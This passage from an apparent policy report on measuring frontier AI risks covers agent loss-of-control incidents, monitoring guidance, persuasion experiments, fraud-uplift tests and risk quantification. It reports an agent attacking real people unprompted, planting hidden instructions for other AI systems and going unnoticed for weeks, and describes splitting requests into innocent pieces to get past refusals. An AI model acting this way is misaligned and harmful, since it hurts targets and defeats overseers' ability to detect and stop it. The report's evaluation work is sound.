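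The July incident proves that a model can attack real people without anyone asking it to, which simulations cannot prove. It also exposed behaviour that the testers had not thought to look for, including the cooperation between separate runs. Case reports are much worse than simulations at showing how common such behaviour is, because investigators write them when something goes wrong and the conditions are often unusual. In a simulation, testers can change one condition at a time and repeat each version hundreds of times. UK AISI got some of the benefits of both methods by replaying a real transcript with changes.

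Real incidents also show how quickly people notice misbehavior. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that nobody noticed for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after an agent got into a government health portal. Such delays matter for the EU's definition because people cannot shut down an agent they do not know is misbehaving.

Earlier tests had given little warning of these incidents. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to its earlier model Opus 4.8 in tests of behaviour. Anthropic had likewise discovered Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour only by monitoring the model's use inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. All of this happened before public release or outside it, which counts against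 the idea that limiting release limits harm.

### What the US agencies recommend

The October guidance contains ten practices for preventing, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting control incidents. Several address faults that UK AISI found in its own set-up. The institute had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had relied on general security monitoring. The agencies recommend that operators list the network addresses an agent may reach, send its traffic through a monitored gateway and watch its actions in real time.

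A list of permitted addresses would not have been enough to prevent the attack if it had included GitHub, where the attack took place and many tools are available. The operator would also have had to block agents from posting to the site while still letting them download from it. UK AISI is building finer controls of this kind.

The agencies tell operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. In the hardened range that Astra solved, for example, a misconfigured router let the model reach protected systems without first compromising the outer machines. After an incident, the operator should pause similar agents and check, for instance by replaying the incident, that the strengthened controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

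None of this is compulsory. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies ask organisations to voluntarily share information on incidents and near-misses with the government, beyond what existing law requires. The TechRadar article points out that the guidance mainly addresses organisations that train or test agents, although the organisations that agents attack may be doing neither. It also objects to the exclusion of prompt injection. The exclusion makes sense for a category meant to capture a model's own tendencies, because a hijacked agent's behaviour is weak evidence of what it would have done without the injected instructions. But Mythos 5 also tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. If another company's agent had obeyed them, that company might have classed the event as an ordinary cyber attack, even though it began with an agent out of control.

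### Automated AI research

In automated AI research, models do the work of improving AI systems, including writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. The danger is that capabilities would grow faster than people could test them or build safeguards. This could happen even if every model did exactly what its operator wanted, which distinguishes it from loss of control. The two harms are connected, though, because a model that does most of a company's research has more opportunities to sabotage it.

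The best-known independent measurement that bears on this is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. In May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. A substantial research project takes months. Three months of work is about 500 hours, or five doublings beyond 16 hours. If horizons kept doubling every 4.2 months, models would reach 500 hours in 21 months, but this assumes that the trend holds where METR has no reliable measurements.

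A long horizon would not by itself mean fast research. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research team's time and a model reduces that to nothing. The other 60% remains, so the team works at most 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. To double the team's speed, the model has to remove half the total time the work takes, including time spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. This calculation assumes the team keeps doing the same mix of work. If coding took no time, researchers might choose projects that need more code and less of everything else, and speed up by more than this.

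Anthropic tests whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research. This is closer to the harm than any score on software tasks, but it is difficult to measure. The company has to decide what counts as a unit of progress, then estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, given that its staff and computing power were also growing. If progress doubles in a year when the company has also doubled its chips, AI may have contributed a great deal or almost nothing. Requiring the increase to last makes the company less likely to mistake one lucky discovery for a trend, but it also delays the warning.

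No outside body regularly measures the pace of research inside the leading companies. In interviews funded by UK AISI and conducted by the research group Epoch AI, AI researchers differed in their predictions about automation. Interviews can help identify what would slow automation, but they don't measure its pace. The companies hold the records that would show how much faster research is going. They have reason to overstate the figure to impress investors, and reason to understate it to avoid the new obligations that apply above the threshold. An outside evaluator could randomly assign similar research tasks to staff with and without AI, as biologists did with novices in a laboratory. That would measure the uplift on single tasks. To measure the pace of a whole research programme, the evaluator would also need the company's records of its experiments, staff time and computing power over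 several years.

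## Manipulation, fraud and sexual abuse imagery

Manipulation, fraud and sexual abuse imagery harm people one at a time, and the total harm grows as more people are targeted. Romance scams alone cost people in the UK about £106 million a year, according to police figures cited in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes how criminals already use AI for impersonation scams and to trick people into giving up information.

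### What counts as manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation usually means persuasion that bypasses a person's judgement, for example by lying, hiding who is speaking or exploiting a fear. It differs from other persuasion in its method, so a test that measures only how far people changed their minds can't distinguish the two.

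The EU code's definition depends on the word "distortion", which the code does not define, though it singles out long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also refers to "strategic distortion", but only of behaviour, whereas the EU code includes beliefs. The framework's examples are organised campaigns, such as election interference.

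Google's 2025 definition of manipulation covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still classes manipulation as misuse, which requires a person with bad intentions. A model that manipulated its own supervisors unprompted would have to come under the framework's separate rules on misalignment.

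A truthful message is not manipulative just because it changes what someone does. If a chatbot gives a smoker a dozen accurate facts about lung cancer and she quits, it has greatly changed her behaviour on a high-stakes matter without distorting her judgement. But accurate messages can still be manipulative. A campaign's chatbot could pose as a neighbour and send a voter only the true facts that favour one side, faster than he could check them. He would end up with a false picture of both the evidence and the speaker.

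Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how a model goes about manipulating people ("propensity") and how this affects them ("efficacy"). The experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the US, the UK and India. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a baseline without AI or to one of two AI conditions, with explicit or non-explicit steering. They then measured attitudes and behaviour, with real stakes attached to some decisions. Separate measures can distinguish an honest, effective advocate from a clumsy manipulator, whereas a test of opinion change alone would rank the manipulator as safer.

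### What makes a model persuasive

The largest persuasion experiments mainly measure effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, December 2025) was led by researchers at UK AISI and Oxford. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in final opinion, in points on that scale, between these participants and a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

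Using facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. Models told to do this shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values were less effective. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point on average.

Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of the far larger GPT-4o. A group without a frontier model could therefore still build a highly persuasive one, and a developer's own safeguards would not stop it.

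The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. Across all the experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them false. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average condition.

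The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims make a model more persuasive.

### Models against debaters and canvassers

In a June 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared models with skilled people. The four experiments involved 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Another 19 persuaders were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best persuaders in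 each group could win up to £1,000, except for the random members of the public, who could earn £10.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

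As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero when the researchers held it to message lengths and delays similar to the debaters' own. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, its checkable claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to 12. Text chat therefore favors a model's ability to write a lot quickly, and the result may not carry over to persuasion on a doorstep or in a courtroom.

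Participants were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (correlation 0.05). False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, which is the basis for the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain, with a confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p.

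Most of the effect on opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

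### From a changed answer to a harmed election or person

A shift of 12.9 points on an agreement scale does not mean that 12.9% of people changed their vote. Even if it did, the effect on an election would depend on how many people had the conversation and when. Suppose a campaign in an election with a million voters persuades 2% of them to talk to its chatbot. If 12.9% of those 20,000 people switch sides on the eve of the vote, the gap between two candidates changes by 5,160 votes, or about half a percentage point. If the conversations took place ten months earlier and only 1.9% still switch, it changes by 760 votes, less than a tenth of a point.

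These assumptions are generous. Most campaigns would struggle to get 20,000 people to argue with a chatbot for 15 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to do it. Rival campaigns could also use the same models. However, a chatbot that people consult every week might renew its effect before it faded, though nobody has yet tested repeated conversations of this kind. Reach matters much less when the target is a single minister or judge, whom the EU definition also covers, but the participants in these experiments were ordinary members of the public.

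Averages can hide serious harm to individuals. If a chatbot leaves 999 people unmoved and persuades one to hand over his savings, the average shift is about a tenth of a point, far too small for these experiments to detect. Researchers also can't ethically try to persuade people to ruin themselves financially. They can measure donations to charity from a £1 bonus, which shows that a model can change what people do with money, but not that it could persuade someone to give away all their savings.

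### Help with fraud

UK AISI's fraud tests examine what a criminal could get from a model. Mai and colleagues worked with police and policy experts to write scenarios for romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to make staff transfer money. Each scenario has versions for a lone criminal without technical skills, a lone criminal with them, and an organised group. The tester sends 12 fixed prompts, two for each of six stages that run from planning and research on the victim to evading detection and scaling up.

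One set of prompts states the criminal purpose openly, and the other asks for the same information in harmless-looking pieces, for instance as research for a security talk. Another language model grades every reply on two six-level scales. The actionability scale runs from refusal (1) through generic information (2) and ready-to-use material (4) to a tool that carries out the task with minimal human direction (6). The information scale compares the reply with what a web search would provide.

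Across 20,088 tests of 14 models, 88.5% of replies scored 1 or 2 for actionability, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. On the information scale, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Splitting a request into innocent-looking parts raised actionability by 0.86 points on average, while jailbreaks applied to the whole system made almost no difference. Open-weight models that third parties had retrained to remove safeguards gave ready-to-use help or better in 22.5% of replies.

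Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave limited practical help. That is a fair reading of the average, but a fraudster can pick the most helpful model and keep asking. In the innocent-looking version of the test, an "uncensored" Llama model with only 8 billion parameters had the highest predicted score for actionability, 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model, had the lowest, 1.45.

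The scores therefore reflect safeguards more than capability. A model gets a low score whether it is unable to help or refuses, and the only models tested without safeguards were small, so the results can't show what a frontier model would contribute to a fraud if its safeguards failed. The study also includes no models released after 2025.

The framework has other gaps that matter especially for fraud. It covers only text, although much reported AI fraud uses fake images and video. The comparison with web search rests on experts' judgement, because nobody ran the searches. A reply gets the same score whether a criminal uses it once or 10,000 times. A model that saves a scammer an hour per victim lets him approach more people even if it teaches him nothing, and a measure of the quality of advice will miss that. Tests on potential victims come closer to measuring the harm. Mai and colleagues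 cite an experiment by Heiding and Lermen in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers.

### Sexual abuse imagery

Testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material through ordinary red-teaming would mean trying to generate it. British law prohibits making or possessing indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children, including realistic AI images, so a tester who succeeded could face prosecution. In November 2025 the UK government proposed to let ministers authorise developers and child-protection bodies to carry out such tests. One candidate was the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to find and remove abuse images online.

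Without permission to generate the images, developers have to rely on indirect checks. They can compare training data with hashes, the digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and delete any matches. They can test whether a filter blocks a written request before the model draws anything. They can also test lawful abilities separately, because a model that can produce both adult nudity and realistic children can probably combine them. None of these checks fully replaces a direct test. Hashes miss new images, and a filter that blocks one wording may allow another. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts can examine images that the public reports, but only after someone has made and shared them.

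Intimate images of adults are easier to test for, because an adult can consent to the use of her photograph. For adults, the EU's new ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, also depends on consent. The ban is in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Cooley says it also covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It therefore does not cover images of an invented adult who resembles no particular person.

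Providers may not sell a system made for this purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* explains that the ban can also cover a general image generator that lacks adequate technical safeguards against such use. Deployers may not use a system to make the material either, but the AI Act does not count people as deployers when their use is personal and non-professional. If a teenager makes a fake nude of a classmate, his conduct is therefore a matter for criminal law, though the company that offered him the tool may have broken the AI Act.

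Judging whether safeguards are adequate will be difficult when testers cannot lawfully try to defeat them. Open-weight models make the problem worse because users can retrain them to remove the safeguards, as with the uncensored models in the fraud tests.

### Why common harms carry weaker conditions

The EU ban is unusual in making safeguards against a common harm a condition of sale. The companies' frameworks for severe risk have no category for fraud or abuse imagery. OpenAI sets three capability tiers each for cyber attack, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, so no preset persuasion score would delay a release. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often suits this risk better. Google sets a critical level for manipulation, but Google DeepMind still called it exploratory in March 2026.

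Defenders of this arrangement can argue that society has a chance to learn from these harms after release. If a new model increases romance fraud, banks and police will see more cases, and the developer can close accounts and tighten its filters. An engineered epidemic would not allow time for this, so it makes sense to concentrate pre-release checks on harms of that kind. Delaying a well-guarded model would also do little to stop fraudsters who already have uncensored ones. A researcher told Fortune (2025) anonymously that manipulation is more amorphous than a weapons or cyber attack and hard to evaluate before release. A limit on persuasiveness could also restrict chatbots that help people quit smoking.

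Critics can answer that difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, yet it has written them down. Researchers can measure how persuasive a model is more precisely than how much it helps a novice grow a virus. The 2026 persuasion experiments had 6,923 participants, compared with 153 in the largest laboratory trial of biological uplift. The link from persuasion to harm remains weak, as does the link from a cell culture to an attack.

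Learning from experience also requires someone to notice the harm. Fraud victims eventually see that their money has gone, although they may never know that a model wrote the messages. In the experiments, most people whose opinions changed after hearing false claims didn't realise it, so they would have nothing to report. Society's ability to adapt also doesn't undo the damage to an individual. For example, a developer can improve its filter after a fake nude circulates but can't recall the image.

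The case for lighter conditions is therefore stronger for fraud, where losses show up in bank records, than for manipulation or abuse imagery. Even for fraud, the case is stronger for omitting a capability threshold than for omitting safeguards. A regulator could require developers to show that their models still refuse when a criminal splits a request into innocent-looking parts, and UK AISI's framework already provides a way to test that.

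## Scoring and ranking the risks

A developer that has tested a model for weapons, hacking, loss of control and fraud still has to decide which results matter most. The tests give odds ratios, time horizons and points on an opinion scale, which nobody can compare directly. Analysts can compare them by converting each into expected harm, the average harm per year over many imagined repetitions of the same year:

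expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + p₃ × s₃ + …

Expected harm per year is the sum of p × s over all scenarios, where p is a scenario's probability in a year and s is its severity in deaths or dollars. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of 100 deaths both come to 100 expected deaths.

### What a model evaluation contributes

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides a misuse scenario into four factors: how many people or groups attempt the attack, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying the four gives the scenario's expected annual harm. The table below uses invented numbers for a cyber attack.

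| Factor | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected annual damage | $20 million | $180 million |

The model raises expected damage ninefold, adding $160 million a year. Even a perfect evaluation of its hacking ability would show only that the chance of success triples. The rest of the increase comes from more attackers trying more often, which depends on criminals' incentives and on how much time the model saves them. Most evaluations measure only part of the change in the chance of success, because they cover just one or two steps in an attack.

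An evaluation can also overstate the risk, since testers often switch the safeguards off. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) suggests multiplying the estimated risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the capability. If only one attacker in ten got that access, and the others carried on as before, the added damage in the table would fall to $16 million.

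Loss of control needs different factors because there are no attackers to count and no baseline without AI. An analyst could start with the number of tasks that agents perform, the share of those tasks in which an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, and the chance that nobody stops it in time. Propensity tests would supply the second factor. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, which build up through many indirect effects.

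### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating a score. The matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. An assessor puts each scenario in a cell, which determines the scenario's priority. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with this method and recommends fully quantitative methods instead.

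Wide bands hide large differences, a problem Krisper calls range compression. Suppose "medium" covers annual probabilities from 1% to 10% and disasters that kill 100 to 10,000 people. A 1% chance of 100 deaths and a 9% chance of 9,000 deaths would then fall in the same cell, even though the first gives one expected death per year and the second gives 810.

A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. With the same bands, a 0.9% chance of 9,000 deaths counts as low probability and medium severity, while a 2% chance of 200 deaths counts as medium on both. The second scenario gets the higher rating, although it has 4 expected deaths and the first has 81.

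Some assessors number the likelihood and severity bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers, but this doesn't make the ranking more rigorous. If each severity band is ten times as bad as the one below, moving from band 4 to band 5 multiplies the harm by ten but raises the score by only a quarter. Narrower bands reduce the variation within a cell, but even if every band spans only a factor of ten, two scenarios in the same cell can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm.

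A risk matrix can separate a trivial risk from a disaster, and a team can fill one in quickly with little data. It works badly for close comparisons, such as whether a developer should next spend on biological or cyber safeguards.

### What the EU code requires

Measure 3.3 of the EU code requires signatories to model each systemic risk using methods that are at least state of the art, and to build on the scenarios they have already written. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Samwald and colleagues allow signatories to give the estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and it may be entirely in words. Their examples include a rating of "moderate" or "critical" and a matrix entry for an unlikely event with a high impact.

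A one-word rating can therefore satisfy the rule on format, though the developer must still use state-of-the-art methods to arrive at it. Such ratings are particularly limiting when developers must compare, in their report to the EU AI Office, the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full capability. If the rating falls from "critical" to "moderate", the office can't tell whether the safeguards halved the risk or cut it by a factor of a hundred.

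### Building a quantitative model

SaferAI, the research organisation behind both 2025 papers by Murray and colleagues, has made the most detailed public attempt to quantify these risks. Its method begins with scenarios. For cyber attacks, the researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 possible combinations in one illustration. They kept nine, ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state, and favoured attacks that were historically common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI.

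They then divided each attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and estimated every factor for a world without useful AI. These baseline figures came from incident reports and from police and industry data. A cybersecurity specialist reviewed each scenario. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and large errors are easier to notice than small ones.

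The researchers then estimated how AI changes each factor, using two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 hacking tasks or real software flaws. They asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to complete a particular step of an attack if it had full access to a model, and a given task was the hardest that model could reliably solve. The experts had to use their judgement because no data connect benchmark scores to real attacks.

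SaferAI collected these judgements with IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The process is laborious. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and the nine who took part each had to provide about 50 sets of estimates for one ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, they had a language model play the roles of five different security experts.

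#### How the Bayesian network combines the estimates

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which arrows show which events affect the probability of others. If an attacker needs to complete every step, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

The words "given step 1" matter because attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of them are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, and the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average chance of passing each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of passing both. The correct figure is 41% (half of 0.9 × 0.9 plus half of 0.1 × 0.1), because most attackers who pass the first step are skilled. An analyst can represent this in the network by drawing arrows from "skill" to both steps.

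An attacker can complete some steps in more than one way. If phishing has a 30% chance of getting the attacker in and exploiting a software flaw has an independent 20% chance, an attacker who tries both has a 44% chance of getting in (1 − 0.7 × 0.8).

The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's stated range, multiplies the values through the network and records the result. Repeating this thousands of times produces a distribution of expected annual damage, which shows both the average estimate and how uncertain it is.

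#### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI available in late 2025 than without it. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing, partly because AI helps write personalised emails.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that the tools of the time could mislead capable attackers. But Murray and colleagues also attribute the result to how the language model represented uncertainty. It often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which removed the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average. Some of the apparent reduction is probably an artefact.

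Human and simulated experts both assessed the scenario of ransomware against smaller companies. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, by up to 70%. These differences multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group was more accurate, but the model's results depend too much on who supplies the inputs to settle a decision about release. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

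### A worked example: the risk of an engineered epidemic

Experts can also estimate the probability of a disaster directly, without working through every step. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants made forecasts for 2028 under various assumptions about what AI could do by then.

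The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the effect of safeguards for a different scenario, in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median risk in that scenario was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if developers also had to keep model parameters private and protect against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders. Comparing 0.4% with 1.5% would therefore exaggerate the safeguards' effect.

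The last column below multiplies each probability by 100,000 deaths.

| Scenario | Median annual probability | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 400 |

AI that matches the virologists adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. In the influenza scenario it adds 950, and the safeguards and screening remove 850 of them. These estimates are low in one respect, because they assume that an epidemic kills 100,000 people, which is the minimum. If the average such epidemic killed a million people, every figure would be ten times as high.

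The probabilities are less reliable than the arithmetic. OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, although most participants had expected this after 2030. Later forecasts don't support the conclusion that the risk therefore rose to 1.5%. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters in connection with the 2025 laboratory trial of novices. The forecasters' median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though AI had already passed the test and the new definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

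The second panel included different kinds of specialists, which may explain part of the gap. Forecasters may also see a test as less alarming once a model has passed it and no attack has followed. The 1.5% figure is the answer to a hypothetical question that was asked before the test was passed, so it is not an estimate of the current risk.

After learning that the laboratory trial had found no significant uplift, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. When they were asked to imagine a new trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median forecast was 0.7%. The risk rises much less than the success rate because laboratory skill is only one factor and some outbreaks would come from accidents or from people who are already experts.

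The choice of experts also matters. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% of the internet group and 16% of the AI group to complete the trial's core tasks. Virologists expected 30% and 40%. In fact, 6.6% and 5.2% did, so those who knew most about the laboratory work made the worst predictions. The groups were small and this was a single trial, but the result is a reason not to rely on subject specialists alone.

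### Rare disasters and frequent small harms

Suppose that a model also gives slightly wrong advice about medicines, causing 2,000 separate deaths a year (an invented figure). Ranked by expected deaths alone, this harm is worse than the 1,200 deaths that AI adds through epidemics in the first scenario, so the developer should deal with it first.

Many people would still put the epidemic first. An epidemic can overwhelm hospitals and disrupt food supplies, so the forecast deaths may be only part of the harm. Some people also think a society should pay extra to avoid outcomes it might not recover from. An analyst can express these views by giving each death in the epidemic more weight.

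| Weight on each epidemic death | Epidemic | Medical advice | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 2,000 | Medical advice |
| 2 | 2,400 | 2,000 | Epidemic |
| 10 | 12,000 | 2,000 | Epidemic |

The ranking of the risks changes at a weight of about 1.7. Choosing a weight above or below that is a judgement about values, so no test of a model can settle it. The case for a weight of 1 is that a person who dies alone after taking the wrong dose loses as much as someone who dies in an epidemic.

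The size of the epidemic is a factual question, and analysts should keep it separate from the weight. If the average epidemic killed a million people, it would rank first even with a weight of 1. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

Ranking risks by past incidents tends to give more weight to frequent harms than to rare ones. If AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, there is an 89% chance that a decade will pass without an additional epidemic. Over the same decade, the medical advice kills 20,000 people. A developer that set its priorities from incident reports would then see only the harm from medical advice.

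### From rankings to priorities

Prioritisation surveys cover more risks than any detailed model can. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, for example, asks experts which AI risks deserve the most attention. Such surveys can reveal a neglected risk or a disagreement between professions. Their averages are harder to interpret, because one respondent may rate a risk by its worst case and another by its most likely outcome. The list of options also affects the results. If a survey divides fraud into five categories but treats biological weapons as one, the rating for each category of fraud may understate the importance of fraud as a whole.

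Even a perfect ranking of risks isn't enough to decide which safeguards to use. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list can fail to select the set of measures that reduces risk most when the measures' benefits are correlated. Suppose a developer can use only two of three safeguards. Alone, a biological filter would prevent 500 expected deaths, account monitoring for biological requests would prevent 450, and a cyber safeguard would prevent 300. A developer working down the list would choose the first two. But if those two mostly catch the same people, together they might prevent only 550 deaths, while the filter and the cyber safeguard would prevent 800.

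### Grading safeguard failures

A developer that learns of a jailbreak must also judge its severity, but more quickly, to decide how urgently to respond. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a shared framework for grading the severity of such failures. Without one, a company can understate a serious failure, and a journalist can exaggerate a harmless one.

How often a jailbreak works is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Suppose one jailbreak works nearly every time, and 5,000 fraudsters copy it from a forum and each steal an extra $200. The expected damage is $1 million. Another works rarely and takes weeks to find, but it gives each of two capable groups an extra 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack that does $10 billion in damage. Its expected damage is $20 million.

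A useful severity grade for a jailbreak would depend on what it unlocks, how much that adds to what other sources already provide, how many dangerous users could copy it, and how long the developer needs to fix it. The last two can change within hours if someone publishes the method, so the grade would then need revising.

Companies already rate software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which helps them decide what to fix first. The basic score measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it, so security teams need other information to estimate the risk. Jailbreaks are harder to grade than software flaws because nobody can safely confirm what a model's advice on a biological weapon would allow someone to do.

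### False precision

Critics object that all these numbers look more exact than they are. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters initially put the annual risk of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Reporting only the median of 0.3% hides this 200-fold difference. Multiplying estimates increases the uncertainty. If a model multiplies ten estimates and each could be off by a factor of two, the result could typically be off by a factor of about nine if the errors are independent, and 1,024 if they all go the same way.

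A precise figure can also make a guess look more reliable than it is. A company that wants to release a model could adjust a few uncertain inputs until the total looks acceptable, and outsiders would struggle to prove any of those inputs wrong.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a developer that releases a model has judged the expected harm to be small enough, whether or not it wrote down an estimate. If it describes the risk only in words, nobody can tell whether later events proved it wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in cyber damage and annual losses barely change, that is strong evidence against the risk model. Experts who estimate each factor separately can also discover that they agree about hacking ability and disagree only about how many criminals will attempt attacks.

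This reply is more convincing for cyber attacks than for epidemics, because cyber attacks happen every day and analysts can use them to correct their estimates. Aviation regulators also have a huge number of flights to learn from. US rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineered epidemics are too rare for anyone to learn from experience whether the annual risk is 0.2% or 0.3%.

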